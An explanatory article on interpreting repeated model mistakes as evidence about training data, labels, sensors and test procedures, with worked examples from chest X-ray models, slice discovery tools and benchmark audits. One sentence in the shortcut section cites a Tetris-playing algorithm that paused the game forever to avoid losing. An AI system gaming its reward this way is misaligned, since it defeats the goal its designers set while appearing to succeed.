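# Interpreting systematic errors of machine learning models as evidence about training data and sensors

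## What a repeated mistake can be evidence of

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. To make one that reads chest X-rays, engineers show a network thousands of X-rays, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and adjust the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished model still makes mistakes. Some follow no pattern, but others recur on the same sort of image and may be evidence of the model's history, including which patients its examples came from, who labelled them, and what machines took the pictures. However, quite different histories can produce the same mistake. Psychologists reason in a similar way when they use visual illusions to study how the eye and brain work.

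### Terms, and a model that reads X-rays

The distinction between systematic and random error is older than machine learning. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when a measurement is repeated. Random error varies unpredictably, and the JCGM says it is generally assumed to average out to zero. Averaging ten readings from a bathroom scale therefore reduces random error but doesn't correct a scale that reads two kilos heavy. You can correct for the two kilos without knowing whether the spring or the dial is at fault. For a machine learning model, a systematic error is a mistake that recurs in the same direction on inputs of a recognisable kind.

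*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on X-rays from two American hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. The model's score is the chance that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

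Part of the explanation is that about 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against about 1% at the NIH, and that the images contained enough information to identify the hospital. A second network correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the pneumonia model scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

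The hospital was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that rules built on shortcuts do well on standard tests, which usually come from the same source as the training data, but fail when conditions change. Such a change is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Indiana was one example, and there are formal ways to classify shifts by what changed.

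The remaining terms describe how an X-ray gets from the patient to the model. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) treats the image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, which nobody observes directly. JCGM defines the sensor as the part of a measuring system that the phenomenon directly affects, which here is the detector in the X-ray machine. The input pipeline is everything that happens to the signal between the sensor and the model, such as compression, storage and resizing (Zech and colleagues shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels). The training distribution is the mix of images and correct answers that the model's examples came from. The learning method is the rest of the training: the network's architecture, the training objective, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters and their random starting values.

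### Seven candidate causes

Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, and Zech and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to rate portable scans as more likely to show pneumonia for that reason alone. If a model repeatedly reports pneumonia in healthy patients whose X-rays came from a portable machine, there are at least seven possible causes.

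| Candidate cause | What it would be in this case | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Most portable scans in the training data came from pneumonia patients | The error follows the type of machine, and goes away after retraining on data where portable and fixed scans have equal pneumonia rates |
| Labels or rewards | Whoever labelled the training images called doubtful ward cases "pneumonia" | Retraining on the same images with stricter labels removes the error |
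| Input pipeline | Ward images go through different compression or contrast settings | Sending the same raw image through the other pipeline changes the answer |
| Sensor | This particular machine adds a haze to its images | A sound machine of the same make gives a different answer, and a technician can measure the haze without any model |
| Learning method | This architecture or objective favours the wrong cue | Other methods, trained on the same data, do not make the error |
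| Difficulty of the task | Bedside images are ambiguous | Radiologists disagree about the same images, and models of all kinds do badly on them |
| Wrong answer key | The patients did have pneumonia and the reference labels missed it | A fresh expert reading, or another medical test, agrees with the model |

Most of these causes have been found in practice. For training examples, the evidence comes from something close to a controlled experiment. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana (0.732) as at the two training hospitals (0.739). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in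 Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the size of that drop is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be chance.

A repeated mistake can also be evidence of how the training data was labelled. The software that extracted Mount Sinai's labels from radiologists' reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other sites used. A model trained on those labels will learn the same loose rule. Castro and colleagues point out that a model trained on brain scans with tumours outlined by hand learns to copy how the doctors drew the outlines, and learns the true anatomy only as far as the outlines follow it. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes a tool for editing real chest X-rays, raises the possibility that a model trained to report many diseases at once uses one disease as a sign of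 another that often accompanies it. When a model learns by trial and reward, the reward takes the place of the labels. Geirhos and colleagues cite a Tetris-playing algorithm that learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

The effects of the sensor and the pipeline are hard to tell apart from a model's outputs alone. At Mount Sinai, the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The Fujifilm images had distinctive text, and the image archive stored them with inverted colours. A network identified the correct department for all 6,254 test images, and it could have used the detector, the inversion or the text to do so. Identical scanners might not have prevented this, since *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) showed that networks can pick up subtle differences in preprocessing. The patient's position is another possible cue. *Discovery of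 a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) mentions both position and the machine as things a COVID-19 detector can rely on.

This could happen even if both makes of machine at Mount Sinai worked properly. A working sensor's recognisable signature becomes a shortcut for the model once the signature is correlated with disease in the training data, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Removing either the signature or its correlation with disease would fix the error.

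The learning method can combine with the data to produce a mistake in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and when the shapes moved, it did no better than guessing. A convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, could not have used that shortcut, so the same pictures would have led to a different mistake or to none.

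Some errors are not evidence of anything in the model's history. Stanford DAWN's *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0*, a checklist of data faults, gives the example of Silky and Yorkshire terriers, which people and models alike confuse. Sometimes the test labels are wrong. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied a medical model that links X-rays to text, and found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in their test material. They were looking for a known shortcut, the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. When they inspected five images by eye, three labelled as having no drain did have one. Five images is a tiny sample, but it shows that the labels needed to expose a shortcut can be wrong themselves.

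### How far a mistake supports a cause

False alarms on portable scans fit several rows of the table about equally well. An error supports a hypothesis only as far as the error is likelier under that hypothesis than under its rivals. Philosophers know this as the law of likelihood and associate it with Ian Hacking. In the paraphrase given in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022), data support one hypothesis over another whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. That ratio is the probability of the data if the first hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds you held before by the ratio gives the odds you should hold after:

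odds after = odds before × P(error pattern | fault) / P(error pattern | no fault)

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular portable scanner has a fault, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that the model's false alarms cluster on that scanner. A skewed training set could also have produced this pattern, so she judges it only three times as likely with a fault as without one, perhaps 60% against 20%. The odds of a fault rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, so a fault is still less likely than not.

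Next she borrows a second scanner of the same make and images the same patients, and the false alarms stop. If the model had only learned to link that make of scanner with pneumonia, the alarms should have continued. She judges the result ten times more likely if there is a fault, say 80% against 8%. The odds of a fault are now 30 to 4, a probability of 88%. Had the false alarms continued, the likelihoods would have been 20% and 92%, and the probability of a fault would have fallen to about 14%, lower than where she began. A scanner of a different make would have been a much weaker test, since the alarms should stop under either explanation.

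She can multiply a second time only because the swap gave her information that the first pattern did not. Repetition is good evidence that an error is systematic but poor evidence of its cause. Two hundred more false alarms from the original scanner would have added very little, because a fault and a skewed training set would both produce them.

The final probability depends on the starting odds. If they are 1 to 20, the same two results lead to 60% instead of 88%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodists, who would leave the starting odds out and ask only how far the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and only where the likelihoods are objective. The engineer estimated her likelihoods, so they don't meet that condition. Hacking himself came to doubt that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence from one application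 to the next. The "no fault" figure also averages over every rival cause, so it may be badly off if she has forgotten one. The arithmetic is most useful for choosing the next test, ideally one for which the leading explanations predict different results.

### The tanks

Lecturers and textbook writers have told a story about a repeated mistake for more than thirty years. In a common version, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train one on 50 photographs of woods with tanks and 50 of woods without, and it sorts another 100 photographs perfectly. The Pentagon then tries it on new photographs, and it does no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

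This almost certainly never happened. The essayist Gwern collected dozens of tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found no primary source, and concluded that the story is "definitely not real as usually told". The versions disagree about the decade, the country, whose tanks they were and how the mistake was discovered. In the earliest printed version Gwern found, a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the weather is reversed and the tanks are in the sun. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the Dreyfuses call the story a "legend" in this article, while Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year repeats the passage almost word for word without that qualification.

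The tank story may have started with a real remark. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed to be its source in an email that a commenter posted in the LessWrong forum discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*. He wrote that about half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested from the audience that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He does not mention anyone checking this. Gwern guesses that the talk was about a project that Laveen Kanal and a colleague published in 1964. If so, Fredkin was probably wrong. That group's preprocessing removed overall brightness, and Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

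People usually tell the story as a warning about careless data, but it serves at least as well as a warning about careless diagnosis. Even in the legend, someone notices that the weather differed and could account for the failure, but nobody tests that explanation. The new photographs could also have differed in season, camera or distance, and the failure would be consistent with any of these. Photographing some tanks in the other weather would have done much to settle the question.

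DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested a similar suspicion more carefully. Their COVID-19 detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Before concluding that the detectors relied on shortcuts, they tested other explanations. Simpler networks showed the same gap, which counted against an overly complex model as the cause. The gap also remained under a stricter labelling rule, which counted against a change in what "positive" meant. They then swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative images, and the predictions moved with the markers, by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

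A diagnosis therefore begins by confirming that the pattern of errors is real and that the reference answers are correct. The next step is to check which other models make the same mistake, which takes little work and helps show whether the learning method is responsible. Further tests then change one suspected cause at a time, whether the pipeline, the sensor, the population, or the training examples and rewards. The last step is to retrain the model without the suspected cause and see whether the mistake goes away.

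## Finding a pattern of failure and checking that it is real

Testers usually begin with the groups they already have labels for. For the pneumonia model, they would calculate the error rate separately for each hospital, department, make of machine and age band. A group of inputs that share a describable property is called a slice. *Gender Shades*, a landmark study cited in *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2022), found abnormally high error rates on images of Black women in models that guess a person's gender.

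The number of groups grows quickly as you combine properties. Ten yes-or-no properties, each of which a group can require, rule out or ignore, already define 59,048 groups. A computer can still search them all. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this and saves time by skipping any branch of the search that provably cannot contain a group on which the model performs worse than on those already found. But all of this depends on someone having recorded the properties, and few image collections record whether a face is in shadow or whether a chest X-ray shows a drain. Slice discovery methods search for groups on which the model fails without needing such labels.

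### Spotlight and Domino

Spotlight, the method that d'Eon and colleagues introduced, relies on what happens inside a neural network just before it answers. The network's final hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers (512 of them in the image models they tested), which you can think of as a position in space. Similar inputs tend to have nearby positions. Spotlight looks for a region of this space where the model does badly, and it gives every input a weight according to its distance from the region's centre:

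weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

An input at the centre has a weight of 1, and inputs far away have a weight of 0. A larger τ makes the region smaller. The algorithm then adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, where the loss measures how wrong the model's answer was. The weights must add up to at least a chosen amount, because otherwise the region could shrink to the single worst input. To find a second region, the algorithm lowers the losses of the inputs in the first one and starts again.

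The size of the region is a matter of judgement. D'Eon and colleagues found that regions with 0.1% of the data were hard to describe, while regions with 10% included too many inputs that the model handled well. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for everything else.

When d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on 20,000 Amazon reviews, the first region it found consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. The model's developers had trained it only on English sentences, so this pattern of errors was good evidence about the training data. The results on chest X-rays were less clear. Spotlight picked out images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both were also easy to spot among the worst individual errors. d'Eon and colleagues didn't know enough radiology to judge whether the other groups meant anything.

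Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, added a way to put the groups into words. Their method has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate model places each input in a space that it also uses for text, so that a picture of a bird lies close to the phrase "a bird". For photographs this model is CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions.
2. **Cluster.** Domino fits a statistical model that divides the inputs into clusters. The members of a cluster should have similar positions, similar correct labels and similar predictions from the model under test. One cluster might contain pictures of empty sky in which the model reports a bird.
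3. **Describe.** Domino takes the average position of the cluster, subtracts the average position of its most common class, and returns the phrase that best matches what is left.

To test this, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with a known weak spot by making a subclass rare in the training data, correlating it with the label, or corrupting its labels. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, against 23% or less for earlier methods, and gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of cases. But when the planted problem was a correlation in photographs, a crude baseline that only sorted inputs by correct label and predicted label did better than Domino's clustering.

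### What newer methods find

Several newer methods use a language model to propose the slices. *LADDER* (2024) gives a language model a set of retrieved sentences and has it suggest attributes that the classifier may depend on. The method then checks, for each attribute, whether errors are much more common in images that lack it. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automatically searches for recurring weaknesses in language models themselves, without being limited to the questions in a fixed benchmark.

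*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model's general knowledge with descriptions of the images. For a bicycle detector, the language model might propose "bicycle at night" as a likely source of errors. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, then estimates the probability that the condition holds for each object. GH-ESD keeps the condition only if errors become more common as that probability rises. The condition "dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this test, but "very distant cars" did not.

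The usual score for these methods is precision@10. You take the ten inputs most typical of a discovered slice and count how many belong to the planted one. Zhang and colleagues report these scores on three sets of images with known shortcuts:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ at 75%, 90% and 95% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24, 0.25, 0.27 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32, 0.52, 0.54 |
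| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64, 0.66, 0.69 |

In Waterbirds, most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so models fail on birds shown against the less common background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender. By this measure, both datasets are close to solved. NICO++ links many kinds of object with many kinds of setting, and even the best methods get about three in ten wrong on it.

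On a harder benchmark of object detection errors, for which three vision researchers defined 21 slices by hand, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and the best earlier method, HiBug2, scored 0.63. HiBug2 searches combinations of tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded". Of the 3,666 slices it returned, 36% matched one the researchers had defined, compared with 74% of the 102 slices GH-ESD returned. The benchmark's errors are cleaner than a real model's, because Zhang and colleagues replaced all predictions outside the 21 slices with correct answers.

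Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's general knowledge. The method scored 0.62 using only the language model's own ideas and 0.21 using only ideas drawn from the images. This is a concern if you want to use errors to learn about a training set, because general knowledge is least likely to cover the quirks of a particular dataset.

Another approach is to build a model whose reasoning is easier to inspect. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models that first predict concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then choose a label from the concepts alone. The method groups the model's errors by the concepts that contributed to them. It scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on four datasets. On Waterbirds, the model got about 80% of land birds on water right, and the method traced one group of its errors to judging land birds to be medium-sized,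 a more specific cause than the background. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds.

All of these numbers look better than they are because precision@10 scores only the discovered slice that best matches the planted one. A practitioner who doesn't know the planted slice can't pick out the best match. The metric also doesn't penalize spurious slices, however many there are. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Domino scores 1.00 on Waterbirds in the table above but 0.53 for an ordinary network in Konforti and colleagues' tests. They took their validation images from the training set, where birds on the wrong background are rare, which probably made the slices harder to find.

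A method can also find a real slice and describe it wrongly. For a group of women's faces that a model had misclassified, Domino gave the explanation "man" and another method gave "native". Konforti and colleagues blame the separate language models that write the descriptions, because these have no access to how the tested model reached its answer.

### Patterns that appear by chance

Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% and its errors are random. If you draw 1,000 random groups of 50 inputs, each group will contain five errors on average, but about 2.5% of them, or 25 groups, will contain 10 or more, which is at least double the average error rate. If a language model then wrote a description for each of these 25 groups, such as "dogs photographed at dusk", you would have 25 plausible but false findings. Slice discovery methods are even more prone to this problem because they select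 groups that contain many errors.

To keep the chance of even one false alarm among the 1,000 groups below 5%, you would have to require at least 16 errors out of 50, which would also exclude most of the real problems. A group on which the model truly errs 20% of the time, twice the average, has only a 3% chance of producing that many errors.

It is usually better to confirm the pattern on fresh data. This means collecting 50 new inputs that fit the description of each suspicious group and again requiring at least 10 errors. On average, fewer than one of the 25 false alarms should pass. The slice with a true error rate of 20% would pass 56% of the time, which is much better than 3% but still not good. With 200 new inputs and a cut-off of 29 errors, it would pass about 98% of the time, while a group with the ordinary error rate would pass about 3% of the time. The new inputs must not have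 been used in the search or in wording the descriptions.

Siegl and colleagues build this into their tool. They split each dataset into four equal parts, for training the model, searching for groups, testing whether the groups are significant and evaluating the result. To test a group, they draw 1,000 random subsets of the held-back data with the same size and balance of correct labels, and count how many look at least as bad. Then they correct for the number of groups tested, using a method that limits the expected share of false finds among the reported groups.

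AI agents can now run much of this procedure. In *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent examines a model's failures, proposes an explanation, and must commit to the test, the expected direction and the minimum effect before running anything. On questions about charts, the agents took 26 measurements of a small Gemma model's behaviour and screened nine as possible signs of failure. Only one survived correction for multiple tests. The agents then devised a repair in which the model first transcribes the chart. On held-back questions, the repair raised accuracy from 49.2% to 79.7%. It corrected 45 answers and made six correct answers wrong.

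The evidence for that repair is stronger than the evidence for the explanation behind it. Liu and colleagues tested explanations on the same data that had suggested them, because the held-back sets contained too few examples of each failure to detect effects. A repair can also work when the explanation is wrong or missing. On a set of audio questions, another repair raised accuracy from 43.0% to 60.2%, although none of the proposed explanations had passed its test.

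### When the answer key is wrong

Fresh data doesn't help if its reference labels repeat the same mistake. d'Eon and colleagues showed this unintentionally when they tested Spotlight. They took 50 ImageNet images of one kind, such as Chihuahuas, and scrambled their reference labels without retraining the model. Spotlight recovered most of the group, although the only fault was in the labels. A slice discovery method that works from mismatches between predictions and labels will flag errors in either one. Among the Amazon reviews, the individual cases with the highest loss were almost all labelling mistakes, such as a rating of four or five stars on a review that called the CD a waste of money.

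Wrong labels are common in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. According to *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a 2021 audit of ten popular test sets estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Newer estimates are higher. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used two separate projects in which people relabelled all 50,000 validation images. 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the first project, and 15.7% according to the second. The two projects disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of the images, which limits how precise any such figure can be.

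Guo then looked at the 1,892 images that every one of 66 standard classifiers got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could correctly name one of them and still be marked wrong. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier could name, so few of these shared errors are evidence of unusually hard images or of a blind spot common to the classifiers.

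The more models fail on an image, the more likely its label is wrong. A benchmark built by keeping the images that current models get wrong therefore tends to collect labeling errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that label error rates in benchmarks derived from ImageNet are 1.7 to 5.8 times higher than in ImageNet itself. Careful selection by hand may prevent this. People picked out clear images of single objects for ImageNet-A, and Guo's human annotator found wrong labels on 10% of a small sample from it, about the same rate as in ImageNet.

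The number of apparent errors that disappear when a benchmark's labels are corrected depends on the rescoring method. Guo tried two methods on the ImageNet portion of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark. For the best model, 51% of the errors were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. When Guo added the correct answers and kept the old ones, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. When Guo accepted only labels for what was in the picture, and dropped images that showed no ImageNet class, accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. This method changed 26% of the model's errors to correct answers, but it also changed 13% of its correct answers to errors, because they had matched labels for things that weren't in the picture.

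A model that reproduces a wrong label may have learned the labellers' habits from its training data. *BigO(Bench)* reports that the 2021 audit used this to explain why larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on corrected labels. Scoring a model against wrong labels can therefore hide a systematic error or make one appear where none exists. *RePOPE* (2025) found both effects in a test of whether vision-language models report objects that are not in a picture. In one version of the test, annotation errors had hidden half of the models' false reports. In another, the number of false reports fell after the labels were corrected.

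For language models, correcting the benchmark can remove a larger share of errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised a range of benchmarks, and the average number of errors often fell by more than half. About 75% of the errors on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, came from questions that were badly written or had the wrong answer in the key. Wrong answers also spread when people build new benchmarks out of old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined suspicious items by hand and found mistakes from older benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU-Pro in newer ones, sometimes in many generated variants. The most common fault was a rule used to build the benchmark that marked the worse response as correct, for example because it met a formal requirement. Other items had no single best answer.

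Leaving the auditing to a strong AI model can fail badly. Guo used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong when both marked it wrong. On ImageNet images that many classifiers had failed, they caught 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they caught one of about 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found. A person should therefore check a sample of the suspected errors and a sample of the answers marked correct.

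### Seeds, prompts and answer letters

Even when the answer key is right, an error may come from the test procedure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the first check is to ask each question several times. Another is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. Liu and colleagues found that a small Nemotron model's failures at sorting words were strongly linked to its sensitivity to such rewording. A stricter instruction to copy the words exactly raised its accuracy on held-out questions from 12.0% to 25.6%. Part of the failure was therefore specific to the prompt and was poor evidence that the model lacked the ability. With multiple-choice questions, you can also rotate the options so that the correct answer appears under each letter.

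Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, shows how much these details can matter. Ali tested whether gaps in knowledge explain why some questions tend to be right or wrong together across a set of models. Gaps in knowledge are a natural explanation because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge should fail all the questions that need it.

The test starts with a table that has a row for each run through the questions and a column for each question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. From this, Ali calculated how strongly each pair of questions is correlated. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix measures how far the questions rise and fall together. Some correlation appears by chance, and for independent answers the largest eigenvalue should be near or below

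(1 + √(number of questions / number of runs))²

Ali first ran the same model many times. The model's knowledge is the same in every run, so it can't cause the model to get two questions right in the same runs and wrong in the others. When every answer had its own random seed, the number that determines the random choices in sampling, Ali found no clusters in any of 12 sets of runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest eigenvalue was 2.56, just under the limit of 2.74. When all the questions in a run shared a seed, it rose to 10.00, against a limit of 2.69.

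The cause was the shared random numbers. If they happened to make the letter "B" more likely when the model answered, they did so for every question in that run, so scores rose together on the questions whose correct answer was "B". The total score hardly changed, because losses on other questions offset these gains. Sharing the worked examples at the start of the prompt also created clusters. One model, Llama-3-8B, tended to copy the letters of the example answers.

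Ali then compared 24 models on 500 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and rotated the options through all four positions. Stronger models get more questions right, so Ali adjusted for overall skill before looking for clusters. The largest remaining cluster depended on the letter of the correct answer. When a question's correct answer moved from "B" to "C", the pattern of which models got it right correlated with the pattern for other "C" questions at 0.60 to 0.64, and with its own earlier pattern at only −0.06 to 0.16.

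This result depended heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. It answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order, so it looked competent on questions whose correct answer was "A". Without it, the eigenvalue for this cluster fell from 49.9 to 35.0, which is within the range that differences in skill can produce. A smaller excess remained elsewhere. A tester who looked only at the original order could have mistaken one weak model's bias toward "A" for a knowledge gap shared by many models.

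Ali's remedy is to count a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all four rotations. A model that guesses with a fixed preference for some letters then has at most a 1 in 256 chance of getting credit. Under this rule, only a marginal excess of clustering remained, at the usual 5% threshold for significance.

These results don't rule out shared gaps in knowledge. Ali's test on a single model was good at detecting weak patterns spread over many questions, but it usually missed clusters of only nine questions. The models had at most 22 billion parameters, and larger models may have weaker letter preferences. Even among the models tested, Gemma-2-9B was about equally accurate whichever letter was correct. The excess that remained after the rotations was mostly due to two pairs of near-duplicates, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Ali did not test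 why the models in each pair fail on the same questions, but common training data is one possible reason.

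## Comparing mistakes across models

If a model keeps reporting pneumonia in healthy patients, running other models on the same X-rays can help identify the cause. A mistake that only one model makes probably comes from something particular to that model, such as an accident of its training run. When many models make the same mistake, the cause is probably something they share, and training data is an obvious candidate. Most large language models, for example, learn from much the same public web pages. But models tested together also share the test questions and answer key, and often a similar design. Any two models will also make some mistakes on the same inputs by chance, so the first step is to measure how far the overlap exceeds chance.

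### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure. If a question has four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

This baseline is probably too low, because models rarely choose all the wrong options equally often. Suppose two models favor the same wrong option, each independently picking it in 70% of its errors and the other two in 15% each. They would then give the same answer on 53.5% of the questions they both get wrong (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²).

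Agreement when both are wrong also leaves out whether the models fail on the same questions in the first place. Error consistency measures this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image classifiers with one another and with people. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong:

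kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' accuracies, and the models "agree" on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong.

Suppose two models are each 80% accurate. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Out of 100 questions, both models fail on 15, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

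A kappa of 0 means that the models' errors overlap no more than chance, and a kappa of 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same inputs. For models of equal accuracy, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains kappa using a hypothetical second model that copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some questions and answers the rest independently. Kappa is the share of questions on which it copies, which would be 69% in the example.

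Without the correction for accuracy, all good models would look alike. Two unrelated models that are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of questions, so the 90% agreement in the example would be slightly below chance for them.

Accuracy still affects kappa after the correction. If one model is 95% accurate and another 60%, kappa cannot exceed 0.15, even if the weaker model fails on every question that the stronger one gets wrong. Low kappas between models of very different accuracy are therefore hard to interpret. To compare several models with one reference, Klein and colleagues recommend a test on which the reference is right half the time. Kappa then equals the copied share, whatever the other models' accuracies.

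Kappa is also noisy. To get a confidence interval, Klein and colleagues resample the questions with replacement many times, recalculate kappa each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. With 100 questions, the kappa of 0.69 above would have an interval from about 0.51 to 0.87. When they reanalysed two popular vision benchmarks, many of the differences between models that earlier papers had reported were not statistically significant.

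Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two further limitations. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models were. Their alternative, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the formula for kappa but changes what goes into it. For each question, observed agreement is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement becomes

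a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option.

With four options per question and full confidence in every answer, chance agreement between the same two models becomes 0.653. If the models give the same wrong answer on all 15 questions that both get wrong, CAPA is 0.71. If they do so on only five of the 15, as random choice would predict, CAPA is 0.42. Error consistency is 0.69 in both cases.

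### Four studies of language models

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average. Most of these questions have ten options, so random choice among the wrong answers would give about 13%. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

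After adjustment for other features such as accuracy, models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more. In the HELM regression, two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,000 questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. Two Llama models known to be related agreed on 97%. Tempting wrong options alone seem very unlikely to produce 99.87% agreement, so text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 probably have a common origin, or one of them learned from the other's answers.

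In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. A model's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The models might have seen some outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly and with extreme confidence. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

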